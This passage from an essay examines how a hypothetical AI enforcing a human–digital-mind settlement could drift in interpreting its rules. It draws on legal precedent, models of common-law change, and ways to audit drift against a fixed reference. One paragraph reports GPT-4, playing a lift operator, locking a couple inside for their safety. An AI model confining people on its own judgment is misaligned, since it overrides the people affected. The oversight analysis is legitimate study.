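# Binding precedent and audits of interpretive drift for an AI that enforces entitlement rules

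## The enforcer, the rules and what interpretive drift means

A digital mind is a mind that runs on computer hardware, either an artificial intelligence with interests of its own or an emulation, a working software copy of a human brain. Researchers disagree about whether any exist yet. Some have begun to ask how humans and digital minds could live side by side. One possible arrangement is a settlement, a founding agreement that fixes what each may claim. Even if its wording stays the same for centuries, someone has to apply it to cases that its drafters never pictured. Interpretive drift is the slow change that occurs when thousands of these decisions, each of them defensible, leave people with entitlements that they never agreed to. Human legal systems try to limit it with binding precedent, published reasons and review. The enforcer is an AI system that applies the settlement. No such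 system exists, so it is an open question whether the same methods would work on one.

### Why an AI system might do the enforcing

Ordinary treaties rely on the parties to police each other, but neither humans nor digital minds have much reason to accept the other as judge. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2020) gives reasons to doubt that humans could police digital minds. Computers can copy software quickly and exactly, so digital minds could outnumber humans within a fraction of a human lifetime, and they might think thousands of times faster. Any protection for humans would have to hold after humans could no longer enforce it. Digital minds would have fears too. *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (Bostrom and Shulman, 2023) points out that somebody could create, imprison or mistreat one inside a computer without anyone else seeing it.

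Among many other theses, they tentatively suggest one remedy, a "treaty bot", which is an AI system that enforces an agreement. It could handle deals that depend on subjective judgement, which legal contracts handle badly, and its makers could copy it exactly, so every copy would start with the same commitments. The main difficulty is getting both parties to trust it. Two rivals might build the bot together and keep its workings legible to both, but that fails if one can hide a flaw that the other cannot find. Alternatively, the less capable party might design it and the more capable party inspect it, but that fails if the less capable party cannot build a good enough bot.

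*AGI and Lock-in* (2023), an essay on how long AI-run institutions could last, describes a similar idea. Parties who disagree about values could design an AI system around a compromise and give it the power to enforce that compromise later. Digital error correction could keep the stored specification intact for millions of years, but the essay expresses less certainty about whether the system would keep behaving the same way. An enforcer has to keep learning facts and revising its rules of thumb, and if its values are a web of habits and intuitions, as human values seem to be, experience may shift them. Its designers could have it discuss edge cases with the parties at length beforehand, but those discussions could not cover every case.

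### Why fixed words leave choices open

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart gave the standard account of the difficulty in 1958, using an imaginary rule that bans vehicles from a park. Schauer (2008) recounts in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* that Hart held a rule to have a core of clear applications surrounded by a penumbra of uncertain ones. A car belongs to the core, while roller skates and toy cars belong to the penumbra, where the meaning of "vehicle" doesn't settle the case and the judge has to make a choice, which Hart called discretion.

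He built on the notion of open texture, which Friedrich Waismann introduced in 1945 to describe how general words leave their application to some cases unsettled. *Open Textured Terms and the Place of Discretion in Law and Ethics* (1982), a dissertation on how philosophers have used the idea, describes such terms as "permanently potentially vague". A term can be clear in every case so far and still be unclear in the next. Longer definitions only partly solve this, because the added words are open-textured too.

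Lon Fuller, Hart's opponent in the debate, concluded, in Schauer's summary, that the language of a rule can never determine an outcome by itself. In a passage reproduced on Harvard University's *legal theory* page, he imagines local patriots who want to mount a Second World War truck, in perfect working order, on a pedestal in the park. The truck is clearly a vehicle, but a rule against traffic is hardly meant to keep out a memorial. If Hart is right, an enforcer's interpretations can drift only at the edges of a word's meaning, whereas on Fuller's view a changed idea of the rule's purpose can also change the outcome in clear cases.

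Parties also leave wording ambiguous because it helps them agree. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) observes that drafters accept an ambiguous text more readily when each can read a preferred meaning into it. This seems likely to happen in a bargain between humans and digital minds. The paper also gives an example of a language model using discretion. The researchers asked GPT-4 to act as a lift operator under Isaac Asimov's three fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people or let them come to harm. A couple who seemed not to know that the city was in lockdown wanted to go to the lobby. The model locked them in the lift for their own safety. When the researchers told it that some time had passed, it let them out, reasoning that further confinement would do more harm than good. This single exchange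 is only an illustration, but the laws certainly did not require either decision.

### One rule and three hard cases

Suppose that the settlement contains this sentence: "Every continuing person, human or digital, receives one basic share of public income each year." The word "continuing" is clearly meant to stop payments to the dead and the deleted. It works well for humans, who have one body each, do not stop and restart, and multiply slowly. Digital minds need not share these traits. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) note in *How to Count AIs* that AI systems can copy, split, merge and vanish, which makes it hard to establish in law how many of them took part in a given event. In *Strange Intelligence*, Schwitzgebel (2026) draws the moral consequence that a framework of individual rights needs stable, countable persons.

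A digital mind stops running in March and resumes the following January. Its weights (the learned numbers that make up the system) and its current state stay in storage throughout. Payment day falls in July. Alexander and Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, a legal paper on whether rights for AI would rule out switching it off, argue that such a pause leaves continued existence untouched, whereas deletion ends it. The paused mind loses liberty, a lesser right. They add that digital systems stop between the ticks of their clocks anyway, so an off-switch only makes a longer pause than usual. On that view, the mind is owed its July share. But they are discussing protection from destruction, not income. The mind had nothing to spend the money on while it was stopped, and if storage is cheap, an owner could store a million stopped minds and collect for each. Their argument also does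 not assume that a mind that resumes on a different server is the same one.

If a digital mind makes an exact copy of itself on the last day of June and both claim a basic income in July, the enforcer could grant two shares, or one, or one for the pair to divide. Shulman and Bostrom leave open whether a copy is a new person or a further instance of the old one. They warn that fast-copying minds with an equal claim to a basic income could exhaust public funds and push an equal payment below what a human needs to live. They also suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their vote with the copies, and an enforcer could treat income the same way.

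Schwitzgebel's argument in *New in Draft*, an excerpt from his paper, is a serious objection to that. He argues that a duplicate seemingly deserves rights similar to the original's, since nobody should be able to create an oppressed version of themselves. He also recognizes that this invites abuse, such as someone making a million duplicates just before a census. Even with a limit of one duplication a year, the population could double annually and grow about a thousandfold in a decade. Merging raises the reverse problem. If two minds that each received a share last year merge this spring, the enforcer must decide whether the resulting mind continues both of them, one of them or neither.

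After an injury, a woman keeps part of her memory on an electronic device. *Continuing* may mean that her psychology persists or that her living tissue does. *Against Coercion* (2026), a paper on AI alignment as a social contract, reports that philosophers have defended both kinds of test for humans and that the psychological one is among the leading views. Shulman and Bostrom endorse a principle of substrate non-discrimination, under which two beings with the same functions and the same conscious experience have the same moral status, whatever they are made of. They also hold that a full emulation can count as the survival of the human it copies, much like waking from a coma.

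Hardly anyone would deny this woman her share, but the enforcer's reason for granting it could cause trouble. If she continues because her memories persist, a paused mind can make the same claim. And if the enforcer has already ruled that a stopped mind does not continue, she has cause to worry about the months when her device is away for repair.

### The vocabulary of precedent

A ruling is the enforcer's decision on one case, including the outcome and the stated reason. Suppose the first ruling on pauses grants the July share to the mind that stopped for ten months. That ruling becomes a precedent once later decision-makers treat it as authority for similar cases. The next paused mind can then cite it and expect to win.

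*Stare decisis* is the doctrine that earlier rulings bind later ones. He et al. credit it with making law more predictable and narrowing the readings open to a judge. In its vertical form, a higher court binds a lower one. If the enforcer has an appeal panel and the panel grants the ten-month claim, every copy of the system that hears new claims must grant others like it. In its horizontal form, a court binds itself, so the panel must follow its own ruling next year. An enforcer with nobody above it has only horizontal *stare decisis*, and no superior will reverse it when it departs from its earlier rulings.

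The binding part of a ruling is its holding, the proposition of law on which the outcome depends. In the case of the ten-month pause, the holding might be "a mind whose state survives a pause intact is continuing". A passing remark that a mind paused for a century would also qualify is not part of the holding, because the outcome did not depend on it. Lawyers often dispute how wide a holding is. This one could also be read as "a pause of less than a year does not end continuation", and nobody needs to choose between the two versions until a case involves a longer pause.

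Distinguishing means declining to follow an earlier ruling because the new case differs in a way the decision-maker says matters. For example, a mind that stopped for forty years claims forty shares, and the enforcer refuses, saying that the earlier pause was short and had a planned end. The old ruling still binds, but it covers fewer cases than it would have on a wider reading. Formal models of precedent are attempts to define exactly which differences justify distinguishing. In overruling, the enforcer instead openly declares that stopped minds do not continue and that the ten-month ruling no longer binds anyone.

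### Drift and the changes that resemble it

Interpretive drift is a lasting change in one direction in how the enforcer applies an unamended rule to the same facts. Noise is variation between decisions on the same facts that has no lasting direction. To tell them apart, an auditor could give the enforcer the unchanged file of the ten-month pause every January and ask for a hundred independent decisions. If the enforcer grants the claim 90, 88 and 91 times in successive years, the variation is noise. It is unfair to claimants who lose for no good reason, but the meaning of the rule has not changed. Grants of 90, 75 and 60 would suggest that the enforcer's interpretation has drifted.

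AI interpreters are prone to noise. He and colleagues point out that a model told to "minimize harm" might count only physical harm one time and include harm to feelings or reputation another time, with no evident pattern. *AGI and Lock-in* proposes correcting random shifts by having many AI systems with slightly different backgrounds judge independently, then following the majority. That should work as long as their deviations are independent, but if all the systems have learned from the same run of cases and shifted together, the majority will have shifted too.

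A single error is also different from drift. For example, the enforcer might misread a storage log, mistake a saved mind for a deleted one and refuse the share. This wrongs one claimant but doesn't change how the rule is interpreted. Drift begins only if later rulings treat the mistake as a precedent.

Authorised amendment also changes outcomes, but by changing the rule through a procedure the parties accepted. Legislatures often do this; He and colleagues describe lawmakers who clarify a statute after courts have had trouble with it. If a settlement's text never changes, the only remedy for a result that everyone dislikes is to read the words differently, which makes drift more tempting. Overruling an earlier reading is not amendment, even when the enforcer does it openly. If the new reading lasts, the same facts get a different answer under the same text, which is drift unless the overruling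 restores the rule's original meaning.

People disagree about where to draw the line between drift and the correct application of an old rule to new facts. An enforcer should take new facts into account. The lift operator that let the couple out may have changed its reading of "harm", or it may have kept the same reading and applied it to a confinement that had grown longer.

The difficulty is greater with copied minds. Suppose the world contains forty copies in the settlement's first year, and the enforcer grants each a full share. Thirty years later there are forty billion, and full shares for all would leave humans without enough to live on. The enforcer now rules that a copy and its original must divide one share, even though the claimant's file is identical to one from the first year. Humans will say that the rule was always meant to keep everyone alive and that the enforcer has applied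 it faithfully to a changed world. The copies will say that they have lost half their income without an amendment. Both can quote the same unchanged rule, but they disagree about whether the state of the world is part of "the same facts". The definition of drift cannot settle that, and any test that could would need a fixed standard for what the rule required at the outset.

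## How rulings that follow each other can change a rule

In the dispute over copies, the circumstances around the rule had changed. A rule can also change while circumstances stay much the same, because each ruling adds to the decisions that the next one has to fit. The American legal scholar Edward Levi described this process in a 1948 essay, *An Introduction to Legal Reasoning*, and *Describing the Development of Case Law* (Henderson and Bench-Capon, 2019) uses his account to outline a computer model of legal change. Levi called case law a "moving classification system". At any moment, a rule sorts cases into those it covers and those it doesn't. When a disputed case arrives, the judge restates the rule so that it decides the new case and, as far as possible, leaves the old outcomes in place, though the reasons for them may change. Often two restatements fit the old cases equally well,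 so the judge has to choose between them on some ground other than precedent, such as a shift in what society thinks fair.

Henderson and Bench-Capon illustrate this with an invented welfare benefit for people whom society does not expect to work. The first ruling awards it to a four-year-old because she is a child. Later rulings award it to a 17-year-old, a 90-year-old and a 20-year-old student, and deny it to a prisoner and a man who spent 75 of his 80 years abroad. By then the exceptions have become unwieldy, so a judge restates the rule to cover anyone who has not yet entered the labour force and anyone who has spent 45 years in it, unless they are in prison. The new rule gives the same result in every earlier case. But the benefit began as an exception to a general expectation of work, and it is now closer to a right for the young and the old. Read literally, the new rule also covers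 a 40-year-old who has never had a job, who would not have qualified under the original rule.

### From guns to motor cars

Levi's example is the law on injuries from dangerous products. In early nineteenth-century England, a supplier generally owed nothing to an injured person who had not bought the product from him. *Dixon v. Bell* (1816) made an exception. A man sent a young servant to fetch his gun, and the servant played with it and shot somebody else's son. The court held the owner liable because anyone who keeps a dangerous instrument must take the utmost care.

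Courts hesitated to build on this. In *Langridge v. Levy* (1837), a dealer sold a father a defective gun, falsely declaring it safe, and it injured the son. The son won, but only because of the false statement. The judges did not want to let everyone who might later handle a dangerous article sue its seller. In *Winterbottom v. Wright* (1842), the driver of a badly maintained mail coach lost his claim against the man who had contracted to keep it in repair. In *Longmeid v. Holliday* (1851), a lamp exploded and burned a woman who had not bought it herself. She lost too, because the court thought a lamp, unlike a gun, was dangerous only when defective.

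Courts then began to treat more things as dangerous in themselves. In *Thomas v. Winchester* (1852), a New York court held a dealer liable for a poison he had labelled as a harmless medicine. In *George v. Skivington* (1869), an English chemist had to compensate a customer's wife for injuries from a toxic hair wash. Henderson and Bench-Capon place the hair wash in the same class. They add that a judge could now reread *Langridge* as a case about a dangerous gun, although the court had refused to decide it that way.

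In *Cadillac v. Johnson* (1915), a faulty car overturned and injured its buyer. A federal appeals court ruled against him because it did not class automobiles and carriages as inherently dangerous, as it did poisons and dynamite. A year later, in *MacPherson v. Buick*, New York's highest court ruled for the buyer on almost the same facts. It expanded the category of dangerous things to include anything "reasonably certain to place life and limb in peril, when negligently made".

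Fernandez and Ponzetto (2010) point out in *Stare Decisis* that Benjamin Cardozo, who wrote the *MacPherson* opinion, stressed its continuity with the poison case. Later judges also stressed continuity with older law. In 1944, a California court moved towards holding makers liable without proof of carelessness while ostensibly applying an ancient doctrine of evidence. In the early 1960s, the same court removed the need for a contract between maker and victim by appealing to rules on unwholesome food that went back to the Middle Ages. Liability without proof of carelessness was a minority view in 1944 and had prevailed by 1965.

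This history is weaker evidence of drift than it first appears. The courts sat in different jurisdictions, so most of them had no duty to follow one another, and they had no founding text to depart from. Henderson and Bench-Capon see the courts as overshooting, correcting themselves and gradually finding an acceptable balance between manufacturers and injured people. Still, manufacturers lost an immunity they had held for a century, and the judges who removed it mostly claimed to be following precedent.

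### Searches that the court called consistent

The US Supreme Court's decisions on containers in cars are closer to an enforcer's position, because one court was applying an unchanging text. The Fourth Amendment forbids "unreasonable searches and seizures", which the Court takes to mean that police usually need a warrant. An 1878 decision protected sealed packages in the post, and courts later extended that protection to luggage. But in *Carroll v. United States* (1925), the Court let police search a car without a warrant if they had probable cause, meaning good grounds to believe that it carried contraband. These decisions did not settle whether police needed a warrant to search luggage in a car.

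| Year | Case | What police searched without a warrant | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1925 | *Carroll v. United States* | A car | Admitted |
| 1977 | *United States v. Chadwick* | A locked footlocker in a car boot | Excluded |
| 1979 | *Arkansas v. Sanders* | A suitcase in the boot of a taxi | Excluded |
| 1981 | *New York v. Belton* | A coat left in a car after an arrest | Admitted |
| 1981 | *Robbins v. California* | Wrapped packages in a car | Excluded |
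| 1982 | *United States v. Ross* | A paper bag in a car boot | Admitted |
| 1991 | *California v. Acevedo* | A paper bag in a car | Admitted |

The justices gave a reason for each change. In *Chadwick* they held that people expect more privacy in their luggage than in their cars. In *Belton* they relied on a separate exception for searches that accompany an arrest. In *Ross* they said that the police had grounds to search the whole car, whereas in *Chadwick* and *Sanders* the police had suspected only the luggage. The *Ross* majority rejected the precise holding of *Robbins*, decided a year earlier, but claimed to follow an interpretation that the Court had kept "with substantial consistency throughout our history".

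*Acevedo* ended the distinction *Ross* had drawn between suspecting a whole car and suspecting only a container inside it. Police saw a man leave a flat that they knew contained marijuana and put a paper bag in his car. They had grounds to suspect only the bag, so under *Ross* they needed a warrant to open it. The majority called the distinction "curious" and read *Carroll* as giving one rule for all car searches. Justice John Paul Stevens, who had written *Ross*, dissented. He found it odd that a briefcase should have more protection when its owner carries it down a public street than when he locks it in his boot.

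In the 1979 taxi case, the Court excluded the suitcase. After 1991 it would have admitted the suitcase on the same facts, although nobody had amended the Fourth Amendment. Henderson and Bench-Capon describe this as a shift in values from privacy towards law enforcement, and they note that Republican presidents had made all the recent appointments to the Court that decided *Acevedo*. The majorities would have said that they were working out the best statement of a rule that had existed since *Carroll*. We can't tell from the opinions alone which account is right, because judges would write much the same thing whether their values had shifted or they were refining an existing rule.

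### A thirty-day pause that becomes seven years

Suppose that, under the invented rule giving every continuing person a yearly share, the first claimant paused for 30 days and the enforcer rules that the mind was continuing. The next claimant paused for 37 days, and the enforcer sees no difference that matters. Each later ruling cites the one before it and extends the longest accepted pause by 25 per cent, so after *n* extensions the limit is 30 × 1.25ⁿ days. It reaches three months with the fifth extension and passes a year with the twelfth. After 20 extensions it is about 2,600 days, or seven years, and the last extension alone adds 520 days, more than 17 times the original pause.

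A digital mind that was paused for seven years can now claim seven shares. If it had been the first claimant, the enforcer might well have refused. No ruling considered whether a seven-year pause should count, and neither humans nor digital minds agreed that it should. The result may still be right, since Alexander and Simon's view that a pause does not affect a mind's existence would support it. A founding example that refused a share after a two-year pause could have stopped the chain of rulings at that point.

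*The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent*, an article on slippery slopes by Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman, calls this kind of process "sorites with precedent". The sorites is the ancient puzzle of the heap. If removing one grain never turns a heap into something else, it seems that a single grain must still be a heap. Philosophers can leave the puzzle unsolved, but a court has to decide each case before it. If it looks only at its last ruling, it loses track of how far its rulings have moved from the original rule.

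In *Precedent Slippery Slopes* (2023), the philosopher Katharina Stevens notes that slippery slope arguments are common in legal decisions and argues that precedent produces a special type of slope. People often dismiss such arguments as fallacies because agreeing to one step rarely obliges anyone to take the next, but a duty to follow earlier rulings creates that obligation. Once the enforcer has paid for a 300-day pause, a claimant who stopped for 375 days only needs to show that the extra 75 days make no difference, not that the settlement was meant to cover her.

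### What keeps the chain moving

Judges can move a rule from A to B, then to C and then to D, although nobody would have gone from A to D directly. Each step looks small to the judge who takes it. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh describes this process in *Judicial-Judicial Small Change Tolerance Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, a post on his blog, The Volokh Conspiracy, where he serialized his 2003 article on the mechanisms of slippery slopes. Rules are vague at the edges, and judges who broaden one a little tend to play down the change.

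A single ruling with a broad reason can change a rule as much as a series of small steps can. Volokh explains in *Judicial-Judicial Equality Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent*, on The Volokh Conspiracy, that when lawyers warn that a decision would "set a precedent", they usually mean that its justification would also support another decision they dislike. If the enforcer pays after 30 days because the mind's stored state survived intact, it has already given a reason to pay after 700 years.

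Past rulings can also change what a judge believes. *Judicial-Judicial Attitude-Altering Slippery Slopes and the Extension of Precedent* on The Volokh Conspiracy observes that judges are somewhat reluctant to trust their own moral and practical judgement, so they may defer to the policy behind earlier decisions that do not strictly bind them. An enforcer that reads twenty grants might likewise infer that long pauses deserve payment, but the twentieth grant adds very little evidence because it mostly repeats the nineteenth.

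Selective citation makes the chain look stronger than it is. The *Belton* majority treated the coat as part of a search on arrest. Justice William Brennan, dissenting, would have followed the luggage cases, and pointed out that the arrested men could not have reached the coat. Both sides had precedents to cite, and an enforcer with thousands of rulings on pauses would have many more to choose from. Along the way, it might have refused three claims because nobody had planned to restart the minds. A ruling that cited only the twenty grants would then appear to follow a settled line.

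The limit can also drift because of who brings the cases. A mind whose pause slightly exceeded the limit gains a share if its claim succeeds, while everyone else loses only a little. Few people would start a case to shorten the limit for a stranger. A successful claim raises the limit and a failed one usually leaves it unchanged, so the limit can keep rising even if the enforcer refuses most claimants. Refusals would hold it back only if later rulings treated them as binding and did not distinguish them. Economists have studied a related effect, in which bad rules provoke more lawsuits than good ones or the reverse. Fernandez and Ponzetto report that, in their model, extra litigation over inefficient rules helps the law improve, while extra litigation over efficient ones slows the improvement without preventing it. That effect concerns how often people sue, whereas the problem in the pause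 cases is that all the claimants want a longer limit.

Judges can defeat a precedent by adding new distinctions, without overruling it. US courts created separate exceptions for soap, hair dye, dog food and fish food as they moved towards wider liability for manufacturers. Fernandez and Ponzetto analyse what would happen if judges had to respect every existing threshold but could add distinctions based on facts irrelevant to the rule's purpose. If distinguishing takes little enough effort and judges are biased enough, one of them eventually adds a distinction that leaves the old rule with no effect, and the law ends up imposing liability on everyone or on nobody. Later judges are bound by the new distinction and cannot undo it. In the pause cases, an enforcer bound by the holding "a pause of more than ten years ends continuation" could decide that it applies only to minds stored in a single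 place. If every storage company keeps a backup elsewhere, the limit never applies again. Actual law is seldom so extreme, so Fernandez and Ponzetto do not think real courts behave this way, and they take that as a reason to reject such a rigid picture of precedent.

Analogy can make one rule more like another. In 1896 a New York court called a steamboat "a floating inn" and held its operator liable for passengers' losses as an innkeeper would be, although a railway would not have been liable. Fernandez and Ponzetto show that when judges feel bound to keep two areas of law consistent, the rules become more stable, but each moves partway towards what would suit the other area. An enforcer that treated pauses like hospital comas and copies like twins would gain consistency, but its rules for pauses and copies would be partly shaped by what suits comas and twins.

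### Why differing judges might improve the law

Cardozo gave a more hopeful account in 1921, writing that the "eccentricities of judges balance one another" and that something more constant and valuable than any single judge's work emerges. Gennaioli and Shleifer built a model to test this idea in *The Evolution of Common Law* (2006; journal version 2007).

In their model, an unleashed dog bites someone. The dog's aggressiveness, *a*, and the density of people nearby, *d*, each run from 0 to 1, and every combination is equally common. A leash is worth its cost when *a* + *d* is at least 1, so an ideal rule would make the owner pay in exactly those cases.

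The first dispute is only about the dog's temperament, so the judge sets a threshold *A* and makes owners pay if their dogs are at least that aggressive. Under this rule, owners are wrongly excused in *A*²/2 of all cases and wrongly charged in (1 − *A*)²/2. A judge who considers both errors equally bad picks a threshold of one half and gets a quarter of cases wrong. A judge who sympathizes with owners picks a higher threshold.

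A later dispute raises the question of where the bite happened. The judge in that case cannot change *A* but may distinguish the precedent by adding two thresholds for crowding, one for gentler dogs and one for fiercer dogs. The owner of a gentler dog is now liable if the place was crowded enough, and the owner of a fiercer dog is not liable if it was empty enough. If both judges were even-handed, the thresholds would be three quarters for gentler dogs and one quarter for fiercer dogs, and the share of wrong decisions would fall from a quarter to an eighth.

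Biased judges have a good deal of freedom to change the rule. If the later judge cares only about sparing owners, the share of wrong decisions stays at a quarter, but all the wrong decisions excuse owners who should have paid. If the earlier judge had made all owners pay, the later one could excuse practically all of them by making liability depend on a degree of crowding that almost never occurs. An earlier version of the paper, *The Evolution of Precedent* (Gennaioli and Shleifer, 2005), gives the everyday example of a golden retriever that bites a man who kicked it, when the precedent makes all owners pay. A judge who prefers dogs to people says that the precedent concerned only unprovoked bites. This distinction sensibly excuses the retriever's owner, but it also excuses the owners of pit bulls that bite when provoked.

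Changing the law takes a judge some effort, so only those who disagree enough with the precedent, or gain enough from a more precise rule, will do it. Some judges in the model are unbiased, and the rest divide equally between those who favour owners and those who favour victims, with equally strong biases. Gennaioli and Shleifer prove, in what they call the Cardozo theorem, that if changing the law takes little enough effort, distinguishing improves it on average, however strong the biases are. A judge who favours owners may undo a precedent set by one who favours victims, but the reverse is equally likely, so the effects of bias cancel and the benefit of considering an extra fact remains. Openly overruling a precedent lacks this benefit because it brings in no new fact.

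The average in the theorem covers all the histories the law might have had. In any one history, the later judge's bias alone determines the ratio between the two kinds of error. Humans and digital minds would live through only one history of their settlement, and the losing side would gain nothing from knowing that a different sequence of judges might have favoured it.

The cancelling also depends on the judges being equally divided. Suppose that every judge is equally sympathetic to owners and would choose a threshold of 0.8. The rule based on temperament alone gets 34 per cent of cases wrong. After another such judge adds the crowding thresholds, it gets about 23 per cent wrong. But both versions wrongly excuse sixteen owners for each one they wrongly charge, so the added facts make the rule more accurate without making it less partial to owners.

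The model also measures success by economic efficiency, but a settlement has a different purpose. If the parties agreed to a crude rule because both could live with it, an enforcer that improved the rule would still have changed what they agreed to, and may have broken the agreement. This seems to me the deepest difference between an enforced bargain and common law, where improving a rule, such as the one on dog bites, is part of a judge's job.

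### When larger departures cost more

Gennaioli and Shleifer assume that every permitted change costs a judge the same effort. Fernandez and Ponzetto assume instead that a larger departure costs more, because the judge has to write an opinion that presents the decision as continuous with precedent, and a big change takes more arguing. Each judge therefore moves the rule only part of the way:

new rule = (*c* × old rule + judge's preferred rule) ÷ (1 + *c*)

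Here *c* measures the penalty for departures. If it equals 9, each judge moves the rule a tenth of the way towards their own preference. Over many cases, the rule fluctuates around the average of the judges' preferences and varies much less than those preferences do. When *c* is 9, the rule's long-run variance is one nineteenth of theirs.

When opposite biases balance, that average is the best available rule. A lone enforcer has only its own preference to average, so the rule moves toward that preference. Suppose the rule starts at 0.5 and the enforcer would prefer 0.8. With *c* at 9, the rule moves more than half the distance in seven rulings and 99 per cent of it in 44. Raising *c* to 999 delays the halfway point until about the 700th ruling, which is little protection when the enforcer decides thousands of cases. The effort of departing from precedent slows the movement without changing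 where it ends. That effort may also be very small for an AI system, since a language model can draft a persuasive opinion for a large change about as easily as for a small one.

### One enforcer and its copies

A rule drifts much further when successive rulings move it in the same direction. On a scale where 0 is the rule's original meaning and 1 is the opposite answer in disputed cases, 100 rulings that each move it by 0.01 in the same direction take it from 0 to 1. If each step is equally likely to go either way, the typical distance is 0.01 × √100, or 0.1. Even random steps accumulate some error, because each ruling starts where the last one ended. If every ruling started from the original meaning, each would be off by only 0.01.

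A slight lean in one direction can matter over a long series of rulings. Suppose that 55 per cent of the steps go one way and 45 per cent the other. After 100 rulings, the lean has moved the rule by 0.1 on average, about as far as chance alone typically would. After 400 rulings, the lean has moved it by 0.4 on average, while chance alone would typically move it by about 0.2.

A single enforcer seems likely to resemble the steady case more than the random one. It brings the same training and habits of interpretation to every dispute, so if it leans towards claimants in one pause case, it will probably do so in the next. A majority vote among exact copies doesn't help much, because it evens out their noise but not a lean they all share.

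Some of the enforcer's biases may offset each other. It might favour digital minds in cases about pauses and humans in cases about copies, and different lawyers could push it in different directions. Human courts don't guarantee a balance of biases either, as the appointments before *Acevedo* show. But human judges retire and their successors may disagree with them, whereas an enforcer that runs unchanged for centuries is never replaced by one that might disagree with it.

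How far a rule drifts also depends on whether the enforcer has a settled view of where it should stop. The Volokh Conspiracy notes that slippery slopes are unlikely among well-informed people who have firm opinions and single-peaked preferences, which means they have a favourite outcome and like others less the further they are from it. An enforcer with a firm view that pauses should count for up to 90 days would extend the original 30 days to about 90 and then refuse to go further, though the parties might dislike that limit. An enforcer that only judged whether each new pause was much longer than the last would have no stopping point. Ten more extensions would take the seven-year limit to 66 years.

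Designers could try to recreate Cardozo's mixture of judges by letting humans train some enforcers and digital minds train others. The two groups' biases would cancel out only if they were opposite and equally strong. If one group's bias were twice as strong as the other's, the rule would still shift in that group's direction, even with equal numbers of enforcers in each.

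## Choosing the fixed point that rulings are compared with

To measure how far the enforcer's rulings have moved, an auditor must compare them with a reference point that stays fixed. In the dispute over copied minds, the humans compare rulings with the rule's purpose, while the copies compare them with the full shares of the first year. Designers could choose the bare text, the drafters' recorded intentions, the parties' understanding when they signed, a set of founding examples with agreed outcomes, or a preserved copy of the original enforcer. These options differ in how many cases they decide and in how easily someone could corrupt them.

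### Why last year is the wrong comparison

Suppose that the enforcer grants 90 per cent of a fixed set of claims in the founding year and that the rate then falls by half a percentage point a year. The auditors can detect a change of two points or more. (How many decisions they need for that is a statistical question for a later section.)

| Year | Claims granted | Fall since the previous year | Fall since the founding year |
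|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89.5% | 0.5 points | 0.5 points |
| 2 | 89% | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 4 | 88% | 0.5 points | 2 points |
| 40 | 70% | 0.5 points | 20 points |

Auditors who compare each year with the one before will never raise an alarm, while those who compare with the founding year will raise one after four years. Looking back three years doesn't help, because the gap is then always 1.5 points, below the two points needed for an alarm. Adopting a new reference point after each alarm doesn't help much either. Over forty years the auditors would report ten separate falls of two points, each perhaps tolerable, but never the total fall of twenty points.

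Engineers who monitor data streams face the same choice. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026), a paper on detecting change in e-commerce data, describes comparing present data with either a moving reference, drawn from the recent past, or a fixed one, a static dataset from before any drift. With a moving reference, an enforcer's auditors can detect a sudden change in rulings in a particular month, perhaps after a software update, but not slow drift.

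### The text and the drafters' records

The bare text is the easiest reference point to preserve, because anyone can check a copy against the original, character by character. It settles clear cases, such as a claim for a deleted mind, but not cases about paused or copied minds. The auditor also has to interpret the text before comparing rulings with it. If the auditor and the enforcer have both come to read "continuing" more loosely, the auditor will find no change.

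Words can change meaning while their spelling stays the same. Solum (2015), in *The Fixation Thesis*, gives the example of a thirteenth-century letter. To understand it, a reader needs to know what its words meant at the time, how the grammar worked and who wrote it, since a baron preparing for war might mean something different from a bishop who wrote the same sentence. Solum also cites "domestic violence", which in the US Constitution refers to riot or rebellion inside a state, not abuse inside a home. *AGI and Lock-in* describes a similar danger for AI systems. Most goals refer to other concepts, and if a system's understanding of those concepts changes, it is unclear what will happen to the goal.

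The drafters' recorded intentions would be better evidence of the rule's purpose. They might show that the basic share was meant to keep everyone alive, which would support the humans in the dispute over copies. But drafters often want different things from the same sentence, and the people who approve it may never hear their reasons. Solum recounts that when American lawyers argued over this in the 1980s, critics of "original intent" asked how anyone could establish the intentions of a convention with many members, whose text a still larger group then ratified state by state. In 1986, shortly before he joined the Supreme Court, Antonin Scalia urged his allies to speak of original meaning instead.

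Drafters can also rewrite the record. James Madison's notes are the main source for what happened at the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787. BC Law Magazine's *A Cautionary Tale About the Notes of James Madison* (2016) reports that the historian Mary Bilder examined the manuscript and found that Madison kept revising it until his death in 1836. He crossed out text, inserted sentences and apparently pinned slips of paper to the pages. Some revisions made the notes more accurate, while others served his later politics. He probably composed several of his own speeches in 1789, and the revised versions make him look less keen on a powerful central government than he had been. *A Faction of One* (2018), an essay on Bilder's book, calls her thesis groundbreaking but predicts that it will have no effect on constitutional law. That could mean that the notes never had much influence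 on the law, or that it is too late to undo their influence.

The parties to a settlement could record every session and give each side a sealed copy, which would prevent later rewriting. But a negotiator who failed to get an interpretation into the text could still put it in a speech for auditors to find later.

### What the parties thought they were signing

An auditor could instead compare rulings with what the people bound by the settlement took it to mean. Solum (2022) defends a version of this approach for the US Constitution, arguing that each provision means what its text communicated to the public when it was framed and ratified. The approach is appealing for a bargain because the parties consented to what they understood, not to a drafter's private reservations.

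Designers could measure that understanding at signing, while it still existed, by putting a few hundred cases to large samples of humans and digital minds and storing the answers. Sometimes the answers would show no common understanding. If 85 per cent of humans but only 20 per cent of digital minds expected a stopped mind to lose its share, the two sides would have interpreted the same wording differently. Auditors could still check whether rulings on pauses had changed since the first year, but they could not say that the enforcer had departed from a shared understanding. Solum notes that some constitutional theorists accept such gaps and call them "construction zones", where officials have to decide on grounds that the original meaning doesn't supply.

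Without a survey, later auditors would have to reconstruct the understanding from old documents. Gedicks, in *The "Fixation Thesis" and Other Falsehoods*, rejects the idea that original meaning is a fact about the past, unaffected by what anyone thinks about it now. If he is right, any reconstruction will partly reflect the auditors' own time. *AGI and Lock-in* suggests storing a huge amount of data about the original stakeholders, so that an AI system could predict what they would have thought about new situations. But if the present enforcer makes the predictions, its drift will affect them too.

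### Founding examples

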